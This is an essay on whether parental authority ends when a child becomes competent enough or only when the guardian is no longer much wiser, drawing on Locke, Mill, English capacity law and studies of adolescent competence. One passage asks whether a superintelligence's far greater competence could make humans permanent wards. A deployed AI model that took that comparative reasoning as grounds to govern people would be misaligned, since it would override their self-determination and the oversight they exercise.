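# Sufficient versus comparative competence as the ground for ending paternal authority

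## The question, and Locke's answer for children

While a child is small, her parents decide where she lives, what she eats, which doctor she sees and when she goes to bed, and they may enforce these decisions over her protests. In most countries that authority ends when she turns eighteen, and the decisions become hers. Hardly anyone objects to this, but it is harder to say what justifies ending the authority, because someone around her often still knows better than she does.

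A daughter of ordinary ability turns eighteen. She can read a lease, keep to a budget most months and see roughly where a decision will lead, though she is sometimes rash. Her mother is far wiser about money, health and other people, and always will be, since she keeps learning too. If the daughter decides to leave college for a job that her mother can see won't last, her mother can argue and plead but can no longer forbid it.

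No official compares a daughter's competence with her mother's before the daughter goes free. Article 1 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child*, adopted in 1989, defines a child as any human being under eighteen, unless the law that applies to the child sets majority earlier, and it contains no condition about the parents. Judges have sometimes treated parental authority as ending gradually. In the English case *Hewer v Bryant* (1970), Lord Denning called a parent's right to custody a dwindling one, which courts hesitate more to enforce against the child's wishes as the child gets older. He said it "starts with a right of control and ends with little more than advice," and contrasted this with a decision of 1883, from a time when a father expected unreasoning obedience until the child was twenty-one. Even on this gradual view, the right dwindles for every parent, however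 wise.

The status that the daughter has just left is minority: the status of someone whom others may govern for his or her own good, as parents govern children. Whoever holds that authority is the guardian, and the person under it is the ward. (Lawyers often keep "guardian" for someone who stands in for a parent. Here a mother is her small daughter's guardian too.)

Much of what guardians do is paternalism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions for it: one person interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without the other's consent, and does so only in the belief that it will promote the other's welfare, interests or values. A mother who takes away her ten-year-old's phone at night so that the child will sleep meets all three. If she takes it because the ringing wakes the neighbours, she does not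 meet the third. The concept applies to adults as well as children. Most of the examples in Dworkin's 1972 essay, also called *Paternalism*, are laws that bind adults, such as requirements to wear a motorcycle helmet or pay into a pension scheme.

John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher whose *On Liberty* is the usual starting point for critics of paternalism, limited his objection to paternalism towards people of "ripe years". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he places the burden of proof on those who resist paternalism towards a child, but on those who propose it towards an adult of sound mind. The question is why reaching a certain age, or whatever that age stands for, should reverse the burden.

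### Two tests

One explanation is that the mother's authority has ended because her daughter is now competent enough to have the right to decide for herself. Competence here means the abilities a person needs to run his or her own life, such as understanding, self-control and the ability to weigh consequences. The level that counts as enough is the threshold. On this view, called the sufficiency test, authority over a person ends when that person reaches the threshold, however able the guardian is.

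The other explanation depends on the competence of both women. Parents have authority for the child's good, so it seems natural that they should keep it for as long as it does the child good. On this comparative test, authority does a person good, and therefore lasts, for as long as the guardian would decide much better than that person would.

Both tests give the same result for small children. A four-year-old who runs towards a busy road is well short of any plausible threshold of competence, and almost any parent would decide much better than she does, so a parent has the authority to hold her back on either view. The results differ for the eighteen-year-old daughter, who is competent enough but much less competent than her mother. Her mother's authority ends under the sufficiency test but continues under the comparative test.

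The example assumes that the mother knows her daughter well and would choose better than her daughter would, judged on the daughter's own terms. This may seldom be true if Mill was right that the most ordinary man or woman knows his or her own feelings and circumstances immeasurably better than anyone else can. But as Dworkin points out, critics have attacked Mill's claim since he published it, and whether it is true of a given pair of people is a matter of fact.

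A scale makes the disagreement easier to see. Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, lists the abilities that most writers on medical consent include under competence: telling the alternatives apart, understanding their main consequences, taking rough account of how likely these are, judging them by one's own values, and making the decision that this judgement recommends. People have these abilities to different degrees. If the abilities are roughly comparable with one another, one could mark a person's overall competence on a scale, and a threshold would then turn a matter of degree into a yes or a no. A person's degree of ability is a question of fact, but it takes a value judgement to declare that degree enough for her decision to stand, whether or not she decides well. Den Hartogh himself wants to give up thresholds altogether and weigh ability together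 with the harm at stake and the person's own values, but one can still use the scale to see what a threshold does.

Suppose competence runs from 0 to 100 and the threshold for sufficient competence is 50. The comparative test also needs a figure for "much better", so let that be a lead of 20 points. The scale and the numbers are invented, and they show only the logic of the tests.

| Ward | Ward's competence | Guardian's competence | Sufficiency test | Comparative test |
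|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child of four | 10 | 90 | Authority continues | Authority continues |
| Daughter of eighteen | 60 | 90 | Authority ends | Authority continues |
| Her friend, also eighteen | 60 | 70 | Authority ends | Authority ends |
| Boy of fourteen | 40 | 45 | Authority continues | Authority ends |

The friend is exactly as competent as the daughter and differs from her only in having a less remarkable mother. On the comparative test that is enough to make one of them free and the other a ward. The daughter could gain her freedom without learning anything, simply because her mother's mind declined. The boy of fourteen presents the opposite difficulty. He cannot yet manage his own life, but his guardian is barely more capable than he is, so on the comparative test the guardian's authority lapses while the boy still needs looking after. (A combined test, on which authority requires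 both a ward below the threshold and a guardian who would do enough better, would release all three teenagers.)

### Locke on the end of parental power

John Locke gave the classic defence of something very like the sufficiency test in *Of Paternal Power*, the sixth chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He was arguing against Sir Robert Filmer, who had defended absolute monarchy by tracing the authority of kings back to the authority of fathers, starting with Adam. On Filmer's picture a subject never comes of age. Locke wanted to hold that all people are naturally free and equal, and the plain fact that children have to obey their parents looked like a counterexample. So he needed an account of parental power on which it was genuine and also temporary. (He thought "parental" the better word, incidentally, since reason and scripture give the mother an equal title.)

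Locke first limits what he means by equality. He grants that people differ in age and virtue, that "excellency of parts and merit" (parts meaning talents) may raise some above the common level, and that birth, gratitude or alliance may oblige people to defer to others. He says all this is consistent with the equality he has in mind, which concerns "jurisdiction or dominion one over another". Each person has an equal right to natural freedom, and nobody is by nature under anyone else's will. So before he discusses children, Locke has accepted that some people are more capable than others and denied that greater ability gives them any right to rule.

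Locke writes that children are not born in a state of equality, "though they are born to it." He compares paternal authority to swaddling clothes, which hold an infant while it is weak and which age and reason loosen until they drop off.

Locke argues for this from his idea of law. Nobody can be under a law that has not been made known to him, and the law of nature, the moral law that binds everyone, is made known only through reason. An infant who cannot yet reason is therefore not under that law. Freedom, for Locke, is disposing of one's person, actions and possessions as one chooses within the bounds of law, without being subject to another's arbitrary will. So the infant is not yet free either, and turning him loose before he has reason would "thrust him out amongst brutes".

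Until a child's understanding develops, someone else has to supply it. Locke derives parents' power from their duty to look after their children during this "imperfect state of childhood": "he that understands for him, must will for him too". Begetting a child does not by itself give a father any power over it. Later in *Of Paternal Power*, Locke adds that a father who stops caring for his child loses his power over it, and that a foster-father who takes in an abandoned child has as much power as any natural father. Even while it lasts, this power does not extend to the child's life, or to goods the child has earned or received from others.

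The step that matters most for the daughter is Locke's account of what made the father free. Under the law of nature, it was being mature enough to be supposed capable of knowing that law and keeping within it. Under the law of England, it was the capacity to know English law, which the courts of Locke's day presumed at twenty-one and sometimes earlier. Locke concludes, "If this made the father free, it shall make the son free too." He measures the son against the standard the father once met, not against the father's present judgement. A man of fifty may have far better judgement than he had at twenty-one, but he was already free then, so freedom cannot require the extra judgement, and he has no ground for demanding it of his son. Locke says that father and son are afterwards as equally free as a tutor and a pupil who has come of age. This comparison supports his argument because a tutor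 will usually still know more than his former pupil.

Locke takes his sufficiency test from the theologian Richard Hooker. A person must have as much use of reason "as sufficeth to make him capable of those laws" that he is bound to follow. Hooker adds that common sense can tell when someone has reached this point much more easily than skill and learning can, and Locke doesn't specify it further. Locke does apply the test on Filmer's own terms, arguing that if the true heir of Adam were an infant king, he would still have to obey his mother, his nurse and his tutors until he could govern himself, and no one would think he had lost his crown by it. Locke says an ordinary man's son is old enough to be free at the same age that his king is old enough to rule.

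Locke's test is reason, which tends to come with age. He accepts that adults without "such a degree of reason" as would let them know the law and live within it remain under the government of others until they acquire it, which some never do. He treats the mad the same way while their madness lasts. His language is harsh, but the exception follows from the rule, since it also depends on what the ward can do, and Locke does not mention how clever the guardian is.

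In the later part of *Of Paternal Power*, Locke separates two parental rights that he thinks people confuse: the right to command, which ends with the child's minority, and the right to honour, respect and support, which lasts for life. A grown son may do well to defer to his father in many things, yet this "puts no sceptre into the father's hand". One may likewise owe honour to "an ancient or wise man", Locke writes, but this gives the man no right to make laws for anybody.

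Locke also explains why some fathers went on ruling their grown children. In early times, when households lived far apart, grown children needed some government, and he thinks no one was "fitter to rule them" than the man who had brought them up. The father's superior fitness gave them a good reason to choose him, but his authority came from their consent, express or tacit. As proof, Locke argues that such a father could also punish a stranger who had killed one of his children, and that this power could hardly come from fatherhood, since the stranger was not his child.

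Locke's conclusion plainly carries over to the daughter and her mother, but his argument carries over less neatly, because his threshold is the ability to know a law and keep to it, which is not quite the ability to run one's own life. In *On Becoming an Adult*, Franklin-Hall (2013) reads Locke's main argument as one about moral agency: a child should not have full freedom until he can recognise the rights of others and his duties to them. That is a fair reading, although Locke also describes law as directing a free and intelligent agent "to his proper interest", so prudence has some place in the argument. A second difficulty is that Locke says God meant parental power for the children's good, for as long as they need to be under it. A defender of the comparative test could then ask why a rash eighteen-year-old with a very wise mother does not still need it. Locke would have to reply that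 she has reason of her own and that her freedom rests on having it. That reply would state the sufficiency test firmly, but it would do little to persuade someone who doubts the test.

Still, most later writers have sided with Locke. Franklin-Hall uses the name "Standard View" for the position that children differ from adults in lacking some kind of practical competence, and that age matters only as a sign of that competence. He quotes Locke as stating it succinctly. He rejects the view because he thinks a person's stage of life matters in its own right. But he agrees with Locke that an adult's authority over her own life does not depend on her being the best judge of it. He thinks others should treat her as the final judge even when she is not the best one, except perhaps where the result would be catastrophic.

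Locke limited this equality, however, to creatures "of the same species and rank". In an earlier chapter of the *Second Treatise*, *Of the State of Nature*, he writes that nothing is more evident than that such creatures, born to the same advantages and the use of the same faculties, should be equal without subordination, unless God plainly appoints one of them to rule. Mother and daughter belong to the same species and rank, as do tutor and pupil. Locke takes it for granted that lower ranks of creatures exist for human use. He had no occasion to consider an artifact more capable than human beings.

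A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in virtually every field, would be such a thing. It might score 10,000 on the invented scale. The daughter still scores 60 and the threshold is still 50, so by the sufficiency test she is as much an adult beside the machine as she is beside her mother. By the comparative test she is a ward again, and so is her mother. Their minority would be permanent, in the sense of having no expected end, because human beings might never close a gap that large. Does the rule that frees a daughter from a wiser mother also hold between human beings and a superintelligence, or does it hold only among people whose abilities are fairly close?

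## What counts as enough competence, and how it is tested

Hooker thought people could judge by common sense when a young person has enough reason to be free, and Locke accepted this. A doctor treating a fifteen-year-old needs a more definite standard. The sufficiency test compares a person's competence with a required level, so whoever applies it has to decide which abilities count and how much of them is enough. Some people will fall below any level they choose, and the awkward cases are often adults.

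### Where to put the level

Mill set a low threshold for competence. The "maturity of their faculties" that he requires of free adults in *On Liberty* (1859) is mostly the ability to respond to argument. He thought compulsion was no longer justified once conviction or persuasion could guide someone to improvement. As Franklin-Hall explains the reasoning, adults tend to know their own circumstances best and gain from making their own choices, even bad ones, so interfering with anyone of moderate prudence will often do more harm than good. Mill also considered adults who are no better at governing themselves than children, and replied that a society has itself to blame if it lets many of its members grow up unable to act on distant motives.

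Mill, who spent most of his career at the East India Company, did not extend the same protection to people in what he called "backward states of society". He compared them to minors and accepted despotism over them if it aimed at their improvement. So a low threshold protects only those whom the people in power recognise as having reached it. Mill's argument is also vulnerable because it rests on how well people fare when others leave them alone. Franklin-Hall points to research suggesting that adults judge probabilities badly and mispredict their own future feelings. If the threshold depends on welfare, such findings could justify much more interference with adults than Mill wanted.

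Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, avoids that dependence. In *Harm to Self* (1986) he separates two meanings of "autonomy": the capacity to govern oneself, which people have in different degrees, and the right to govern oneself, which a person either has or lacks. The capacity does not by itself establish the right, so Feinberg argues that respect is due to choices that are really the person's own. He borrows Mill's case of a man about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. A bystander who pulls him back does not thwart his will, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Feinberg regards such a choice as foreign to the person who makes it, so protecting him from it resembles protecting him from someone else.

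For Feinberg, a choice fails to be one's own if one couldn't help it or didn't really know what one was doing. Being unable to help it takes something like a violent passion, a mental illness or a powerful addiction, not ordinary weakness of will. A four-year-old's inexperience affects nearly everything she chooses, so nobody can correct it in a sentence, as the bystander can correct the mistake of the man at the bridge. She has to grow up. Feinberg's level of competence therefore excludes small children, some adults who are ill, and any adult for as long as a serious mistake lasts. Whether it excludes a sensible fifteen-year-old is much less clear.

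The Kantian philosopher Tamar Schapiro requires more. In *What Is a Child?* (1999) she argues that an autonomous will requires reflective agency, the capacity to step back from one's desires and use settled values to decide which to act on. On this account, a child without settled values has no will of her own for a parent to override. Schapiro thinks children acquire a will of their own partly through play, by trying out different ways of being a person, and that adolescents are still doing this in earnest. That would explain why parents may govern a fifteen-year-old who fully understands what she is doing. But Franklin-Hall notes that many adults also lack firm commitments, are still searching for themselves or have never questioned the values they grew up with. Schapiro accepts that, strictly speaking, nobody achieves full autonomy in Kant's sense. She therefore needs to say how close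 a person must come, and it is hard to see how she could do so without considering how close most adults come.

Philosophers who tie freedom to moral reasoning face the same problem. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg divided moral development into six stages, from avoiding punishment, through respect for fixed rules and law at the fourth stage, to reasoning from the principles that underlie the rules. For *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (1983), Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues interviewed 58 American boys repeatedly over twenty years. By the age of 36, only 62% had reached the fourth stage, and fewer than one in ten ever reached the fifth. Nobody reached the sixth, and the researchers dropped it. The sample was small and entirely male, but a threshold at the fifth stage would clearly make most adults wards. Robert Noggle, a philosopher who also appeals to moral agency, requires only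 that a person be able to act on moral considerations without direct reward or punishment. Franklin-Hall observes that most adolescents can easily do this.

Setting the level very low doesn't work either. Atance and Meltzoff (2005) asked small children to imagine themselves in some future situation and to pick the item they would need there. Among three-year-olds 74% chose correctly, among four-year-olds 91%, and among five-year-olds 97%. People often say that children cannot appreciate their future interests, yet most of these children could do so in a simple case, and nobody would let a five-year-old run her own life on the strength of it. The threshold has to be some degree of foresight, self-control and understanding, and these experiments cannot tell anyone which degree. (John Rawls, who held that a certain minimum of the sense of justice entitles a person to equal liberty, did not say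 exactly where the minimum lies.)

In *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, Bromwich and Millum (2026) reject the idea of a single level of competence and argue that competence consists of two rights. One is the power to change what others may do, for example by consenting to an injection or selling a bicycle. The other is a claim that others should not interfere, for one's own good, with one's decisions. The power requires only the capacity to value something, that is, to think it worthwhile and be steadily disposed to treat it as a reason. The claim requires the capacity to be responsible for what one does. To be responsible, a person must understand the relevant facts, see how they bear on her situation and reason from her values to a decision.

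Unlike a toddler, an eight-year-old can buy a toy with her pocket money, though her parents may still stop her from making dangerous choices. Bromwich and Millum's main example is a man with moderate dementia who has given blood for years. He can validly consent to give it again. But he also wants to join a risky drug trial because he mistakenly believes the drug will cure him, and somebody else may intervene in that decision.

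If they are right, minority ends at the higher of the two levels, because the authority a parent loses when a child grows up is the authority to interfere for the child's own good. They put the level there because someone who can be responsible for her actions can also take responsibility for harm to herself. When she knowingly refuses help, a would-be guardian should normally disregard that harm, regardless of the guardian's own ability.

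### How English law gets a yes or a no

Judges have to rule on competence even while philosophers disagree about it. In December 1980 the British health department advised doctors that, in exceptional cases, they could prescribe contraception to a girl under sixteen without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters under that age, asked the courts to declare the advice unlawful. She lost at first, won in the Court of Appeal, and then lost by three to two in the House of Lords, in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985).

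Lord Fraser found no statute that obliged him to treat every girl under sixteen as incapable of consent. A girl under that age could consent to contraceptive treatment if she had "sufficient understanding and intelligence" to know what it involved. For medical treatment in general, he required that a young patient be able to understand what the doctor proposed and express his or her own wishes. He thought it close to absurd that a fifteen-year-old could not consent to having a broken arm set. Whether a particular child could consent was a question of fact about that child.

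In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Parker had found this kind of case-by-case inquiry "singularly unattractive and impracticable" and preferred a fixed age. Lord Fraser answered that wise parents in practice relax their control gradually, according to the child's understanding, and that courts should recognise this. He also rejected an 1860 opinion in which a chief justice had said that a girl's precocity was no reason to free her sooner, since precocity without control might ruin her.

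Lord Scarman stated the principle more broadly. He said that parental rights derive from parental duty and last only as long as the child needs them for protection. *Gillick competence*, a guide from the MDU, a British medical defence organisation, quotes him as saying that the parental right yields once the child has enough understanding and intelligence "to be capable of making up his own mind" on the matter. He required the girl in this case to understand the moral and family questions as well as the medical ones, including the emotional effects of pregnancy and abortion. Many adults take the pill without having thought all of this through, and doctors do not ask them to.

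"Sufficient" in these speeches means sufficient for the decision. Neither judge asked whether Mrs Gillick understood contraception better than her daughters did, or whether she would choose better for them. Lord Fraser did, however, compare parents with doctors. He said that parents are the best judges of a child's welfare in the overwhelming majority of cases, but that a doctor is sometimes a better judge. He let the doctor go ahead without the parents only on five conditions. The girl must understand the advice, and the doctor must have failed to persuade her to involve her parents. She must be very likely to have sex with or without contraception, her health must be likely to suffer without it, and her best interests must require it.

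Lord Fraser's conditions require the girl to be competent, but even if she understands everything, she does not get the pill if the doctor thinks it is not in her interests. These conditions come closer to giving her a different guardian for this one purpose than to releasing her from guardianship. Lord Scarman's formula does resemble the sufficiency test, but later judges qualified it. In *Re W* (1992) the Court of Appeal held that a court could override a sixteen-year-old's refusal of treatment for anorexia even if she was competent to decide.

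For adults in England and Wales, the rules are in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Section 1 presumes that everyone has capacity until someone establishes otherwise. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide before taking all practicable steps to help her do so, or merely because her decision is unwise. According to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*, a person with the necessary ability has the right to make "irrational or eccentric decisions" that others may think are against her interests. Someone else may decide for her only when she lacks capacity, and must then act in her best interests and consider whether a less restrictive course would work.

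Under section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity only in relation to a particular matter at a particular time. A man may be unable to decide about surgery on Monday but able to on Thursday, or unable to manage investments but able to choose where to live. The cause must be an impairment of the mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it works. A healthy adult who reasons badly about money may therefore keep making his own financial decisions, even if his accountant would make much better ones. Section 3 lists the abilities needed to make a decision, and Parliament set a fairly low standard for most of them.

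| Ability in section 3 | What is enough |
|---|---|
| Understanding the relevant information | Following an explanation that suits the person, for example in simple language or with pictures |
| Retaining the information | Holding it long enough to decide, even if only for a short time |
| Using or weighing the information | Doing so in the course of deciding; the information includes the foreseeable consequences of each choice and of not choosing |
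| Communicating the decision | Speech, sign language or any other means |

A person who cannot do one of these is unable to make the decision. All four are matters of degree, above all the weighing, and the Act sets no number or scale for them, so somebody has to judge how much weighing is enough. Disputes are decided on the balance of probabilities, which concerns how sure the judge is, not how well the person weighs the information. A judge who thinks it 60% likely that a woman cannot weigh the information must find that she lacks capacity, and one who thinks it 40% likely must leave her free to decide.

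Whether a young person is presumed to have capacity depends on age, and the presumption matters most in close cases. ABDO's *C7.3.1 Gillick Competence*, professional guidance for British opticians, summarises the law as presuming capacity in people over sixteen but not in younger people. A seventeen-year-old therefore starts with a presumption of capacity that a fifteen-year-old of equal ability lacks.

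A doctor's opinion about the best choice is not part of the test of capacity under the Act, but it often prompts the test. Schöne-Seifert (2017), in *Patients' Decision-Making Competence*, follows den Hartogh in observing that doctors begin to doubt a patient's competence mainly when the patient departs from their advice. Schöne-Seifert accepts this as a sensible way to detect incompetence, provided that everyone treats an odd decision as a reason to investigate and not as proof. But a patient who agrees with her doctor may never have to show that she can weigh information.

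### What the studies measured

Psychologists have tried to find out when young people reach the level of competence the law requires. In *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions*, Weithorn and Campbell (1982) interviewed 96 people, 24 each at the ages of 9, 14, 18 and 21, with equal numbers of males and females. Each heard four hypothetical treatment dilemmas. The researchers scored the answers by four standards drawn from law: whether the person made a choice, whether the choice was reasonable, whether the reasons for it were rational, and whether the person understood the information.

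Overall, the fourteen-year-olds did no worse than the adults. The nine-year-olds understood less and reasoned less well, but the treatments they preferred were about as reasonable as the adults'. They would have passed a test based only on outcomes. Weithorn and Campbell concluded that the law should not presume adolescents incapable of deciding about their own health care.

The study is small for such a broad conclusion. A comparison between two groups of 24 will miss a difference of half a standard deviation more often than not, so the fourteen-year-olds may have been somewhat behind. They also answered questions about hypothetical illnesses in a calm interview, with nothing at stake and no friends in the room.

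Icenogle and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, tested a far larger group, 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, and looked at what calm interviews leave out. Cognitive capacity, which underlies logical thinking, reached adult levels at around 16. Psychosocial maturity, meaning the ability to restrain oneself when something is exciting, upsetting or risky, did so only after 18. They concluded that a legal system may reasonably use different ages for different purposes, with a lower one for decisions that people can make slowly and with advice. Medical consent is usually such a decision. Running one's own life also involves decisions made quickly or without advice, so on these figures the rash eighteen-year-old daughter may have an adult's cognitive capacity but not yet an adult's psychosocial maturity.

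David Moshman, a developmental psychologist, doubts that the remaining gap is substantial. In his review *Adolescent Rationality* (2013), he argues that adolescents differ in kind from children, but that no form of rationality or irrationality separates them from adults. He adds that adults are less rational than people suppose. His view is compatible with Icenogle and colleagues' results, since two groups can differ on average while most of their members overlap. Franklin-Hall cites a study by Millstein and Halpern-Felsher (2002) that even suggests adolescents are more averse to risk than young adults.

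"Adult levels" is an odd standard for a test that is supposed to be absolute. Weithorn and Campbell, like Icenogle and colleagues, treat young people as having enough ability when they score about as well as older people. The threshold therefore depends on how the adults in the sample scored. The researchers did not measure how much understanding it takes to choose a treatment or live alone and then check who had it. If a court used the adult average as the threshold for individuals, roughly half of all adults would fail.

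Hein and colleagues (2014), whom Bromwich and Millum cite, came closer to measuring children against the task. They gave 161 patients aged 6 to 18 a standard interview about taking part in medical research, and compared the scores with the judgements of experts who had assessed each child by set criteria for competence. Children younger than 9.6 years were unlikely to be competent, and those older than 11.2 probably were. These ages are well below those at which most countries let children consent for themselves. They are also below Weithorn and Campbell's figure of 14, though that study tested no one between 9 and 14. But the standard in Hein's study depends on what the experts thought sufficient, and they presumably based that on the people they know.

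A standard of competence may have to refer to ordinary people, and Schöne-Seifert thinks it should. She proposes an "ordinary person standard" for medical decisions. A patient must understand ideas such as disease, death and risk, and have a decent memory, ordinary skill with numbers, and some values by which to judge how each option would affect her life. Schöne-Seifert bases this standard on the premise that ordinary people are entitled to shape their own lives, not on data about how well they do. She concludes that a standard most of them failed would have to be wrong.

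Locke argued in much the same way that what made the father free must free the son too. The daughter then has to be about as able as people in general, however wise her own mother is, whereas the comparative test measures her against her mother. The threshold could still move if what people in general can do, or need to do, changed. An absolute threshold would not move with what people can do, though it could move with what they need to do.

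### Thresholds that rise with the stakes

So far, the required level of competence has varied only with how hard the decision is. Many doctors and lawyers also let it vary with what the person stands to lose. MDDUS's *My child, my choice*, an article from another British medical defence organisation, quotes the first judge in the Gillick case as saying that a child's capacity depends partly on "the nature of the consent required". In ABDO's guidance, the understanding a child needs depends on how serious the decision is.

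The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock gave this practice its best-known defence in *Deciding for Others* (1989). On their view, called risk-relative competence, the more harm a patient can expect from acting on her choice, the more capable she must be, and the more certain others must be that she is. They reason that any standard has to balance her self-determination against her well-being. There is little reason to be strict when little can go wrong, but mistaking an incompetent patient for a competent one does far more harm when she may die.

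The ethicist James Drane had earlier proposed three standards of competence. A patient could consent to safe and beneficial treatment if she was conscious and could express consent in some way. For a dangerous treatment that offered the only chance of recovery, she had to understand her condition and the proposal. To refuse something safe and highly beneficial, she also had to be reflective and self-critical. A woman with severe dementia could therefore accept antibiotics for an infection but not refuse them.

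Doctors may call a choice risky whenever they dislike it. Roberts (2017), in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, tries to avoid this problem by measuring risk according to the patient's own values. He defines competence as the capacities to acquire knowledge, reason from ends to means, and form and revise a plan of life. The required level of these capacities depends on how badly the choice could damage the patient's own plans.

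Roberts imagines a woman who has long wanted one leg amputated, has lived for periods with the leg immobilised, and accepts the inconvenience. The operation fits her plans, so it counts as low-risk for her and she has to meet only a low threshold of competence. Roberts also imagines a magician who asks a surgeon to remove his hand, but who still dreams of performing full time and hates depending on others. His threshold is therefore high, and he fails it, although he would have met the woman's. Roberts says that stopping him is closer to making him live by his values than to preventing him from doing so.

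This protects unusual people from conventional doctors, but it is harder on people who change their minds. The magician may have decided that he no longer cares about magic, and Roberts counts the capacity to revise a life plan as one of the capacities that make a person competent. Yet the old plan determines how competent the magician must be to act on the new one, at least until he convinces the psychiatrist that he has really given the old one up.

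Bromwich and Millum object that risk has nothing to do with ability. A juggler who can manage three balls but not four lacks competence with four because she keeps dropping them, not because a fourth ball is dangerous. They describe a young woman with a mild cognitive impairment and acute appendicitis. The decision about surgery is a matter of life and death, but it is simple, and she makes it correctly for the right reason. The decision about whether to have one more X-ray first is minor, but she can't make it because it requires weighing a tiny long-term cancer risk, the cost and a small chance of catching a misdiagnosis. Someone applying a risk-relative standard could judge her competent to decide about the X-ray but not the surgery, even though the surgery is the only decision she understands.

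The philosopher Ian Wilks had argued that risk can still affect competence. A poor tightrope walker, he said, is competent to walk with a safety net and incompetent without one, though his skill is the same in both cases. Schöne-Seifert replies, as others had, that the patient's task resembles deciding whether to walk without the net. That decision requires a realistic view of one's own skill and of what a fall would do, which a poor walker may well have. She also rejects the idea that someone could be competent to accept a treatment but incompetent to refuse it, because choosing requires comparing the options, and anyone who can compare them is competent to choose either.

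Schöne-Seifert's more serious charge is that adjusting the standard of competence conceals paternalism. If a hospital promises never to overrule competent patients for their own good, but raises the standard whenever a choice looks harmful enough, the promise doesn't protect them. Some choices, such as suicide, may even require more competence than any patient has. Drane's lowest standard, meanwhile, treats severely demented patients as having authority, but only while they agree with the doctor. Schöne-Seifert thinks doctors should often follow these patients' wishes but say openly that someone else is responsible for the decision.

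DeMarco (2002), in *Competence and Paternalism*, argues that the standard of competence should stay fixed, but that doctors should ask for clearer evidence that the patient meets it when the risk is high. He tests this approach on two cases of amputation and finds that it accounts better for good decisions than a sliding scale does. On his view, a woman who refuses to have a gangrenous foot removed may have to talk to a psychiatrist, but she has to meet the same standard as for a minor operation.

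Buchanan and Brock answered fallback positions of this kind in their reply to Feinberg, who wanted choices to be more fully voluntary the more dangerous they were. They argued that any stricter policy will stop some competent people by mistake, and that accepting this requires putting harm prevention ahead of autonomy. Schöne-Seifert disagrees, arguing that a policy that prevents many people from harming themselves through incompetence, and wrongly stops very few, can be justified even if autonomy comes first. Buchanan and Brock's argument counts against DeMarco only if his demand for evidence is so strict that many competent patients fail it. English judges have limited room to adopt his proposal because section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* applies the balance of probabilities to every question of capacity. They can look harder at a dangerous decision, but they cannot require a higher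 degree of certainty.

Den Hartogh agrees with these critics that a sliding threshold conceals paternalism, but he recommends the opposite remedy. DeMarco wrote that paternalism is "too controversial to be buried in a concept of competence", and wanted to keep risk out of the concept. Den Hartogh would give up thresholds altogether and consider risk openly. He says doctors who use a variable standard are already weighing risk against the patient's abilities and her autonomy, and should admit it. The drawback is that no level of ability would then guarantee that a person's choice stands.

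Whether a threshold that rises with the stakes is still a threshold depends on how it rises. On the invented scale where the daughter scores 60 and her mother 90, suppose the required level starts at 30 and rises by one point for each point of harm a choice might do. Leaving college might do 20 points of harm, so the level is 50 and the daughter may leave. Refusing an operation that would probably save her life might do 60, so the level is 90, which her mother just reaches and hardly anyone else does. Each decision still has a required level, and ability alone determines who reaches it. But unless the level stops rising at a point ordinary adults can reach, they will be treated as wards in the decisions that could harm them most.

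Another difficulty is deciding what counts as harm. If harm means being worse off than she is now, her mother's wisdom doesn't affect how competent the daughter must be. But it does if harm means being worse off than she would have been under the best available plan. Suppose the daughter and her equally able friend both want to leave college for the same job. The friend's mother could find a plan that was 10 points better, and the daughter's mother one that was 40 points better. The friend then needs a score of 40 and the daughter needs 70, so the friend may go and the daughter may not, just as on the comparative test.

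Drane's strictest standard of competence applies when a patient refuses a treatment that would do her a great deal of good. As doctors become able to do more for her, she loses more by refusing, so she has to be more competent to refuse.

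## Whether superior competence can ground authority

When a patient has to be more competent because her doctors can do more for her, the doctors' ability helps set the threshold, though no one has argued that it should. A defender of the comparative test would rather count that ability openly. Suppose the mother wants only her daughter's good and is right about such things nine times in ten. She can see that the job will last only a few months, that her daughter will struggle to get back into college afterwards, and that she will regret leaving by the daughter's own standards. The daughter passes the threshold by ten points on the invented scale. The defender can ask why those ten points should count for more than the mother's foresight, motives and reliability.

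The example still leaves room for doubt, because mothers misjudge their children and sometimes want things for themselves. Aristotle imagined a superior whom nobody would doubt on either count.

### Aristotle's outstanding man

In the third book of the *Politics*, Aristotle asks whether the rich, the well-born, the virtuous or the mass of citizens should govern a city. He holds that superiority entitles a person to something only if it bears on the task. The best flute should go to the best player, since being well-born doesn't make anyone play better. The same reasoning seems to give the highest office to whoever would govern best.

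Aristotle mostly resists the conclusion that superior competence grounds authority. If the virtuous may rule because they are better than other people, then a man who is better than the rest of the virtuous may rule them too. He also thinks that many people of moderate ability can outdo one excellent person by pooling what they know, as a feast to which everyone contributes can be better than one provided by a single host. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (epistocracy is rule by those who know best), the American political philosopher David Estlund compares this with a standardised test. The top scorer would do worse alone than in a team with the next few, although each of them lowers the team's average. Aristotle also argues that the expert is not always the best judge, since a householder judges a house better than its builder does. The daughter might likewise argue that she can judge her life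 better than her father can, because she is the one who has to live it.

Aristotle makes an exception for a man whose virtue and political ability are so great that those of everyone else together bear no comparison with his. Treating him as an equal would be unjust to him, and anyone who tried to make laws for him would be ridiculous. Democracies temporarily banished people who stood out too far, and the tyrant Periander advised a fellow tyrant to get rid of them. Aristotle sees some justice in banishing people who have grown too rich or popular, but he thinks nobody would propose it for a man of outstanding virtue. Nor could the citizens make him take his turn at being ruled, which would be like claiming to rule over Zeus. They can only obey him gladly, "not in turn, but always".

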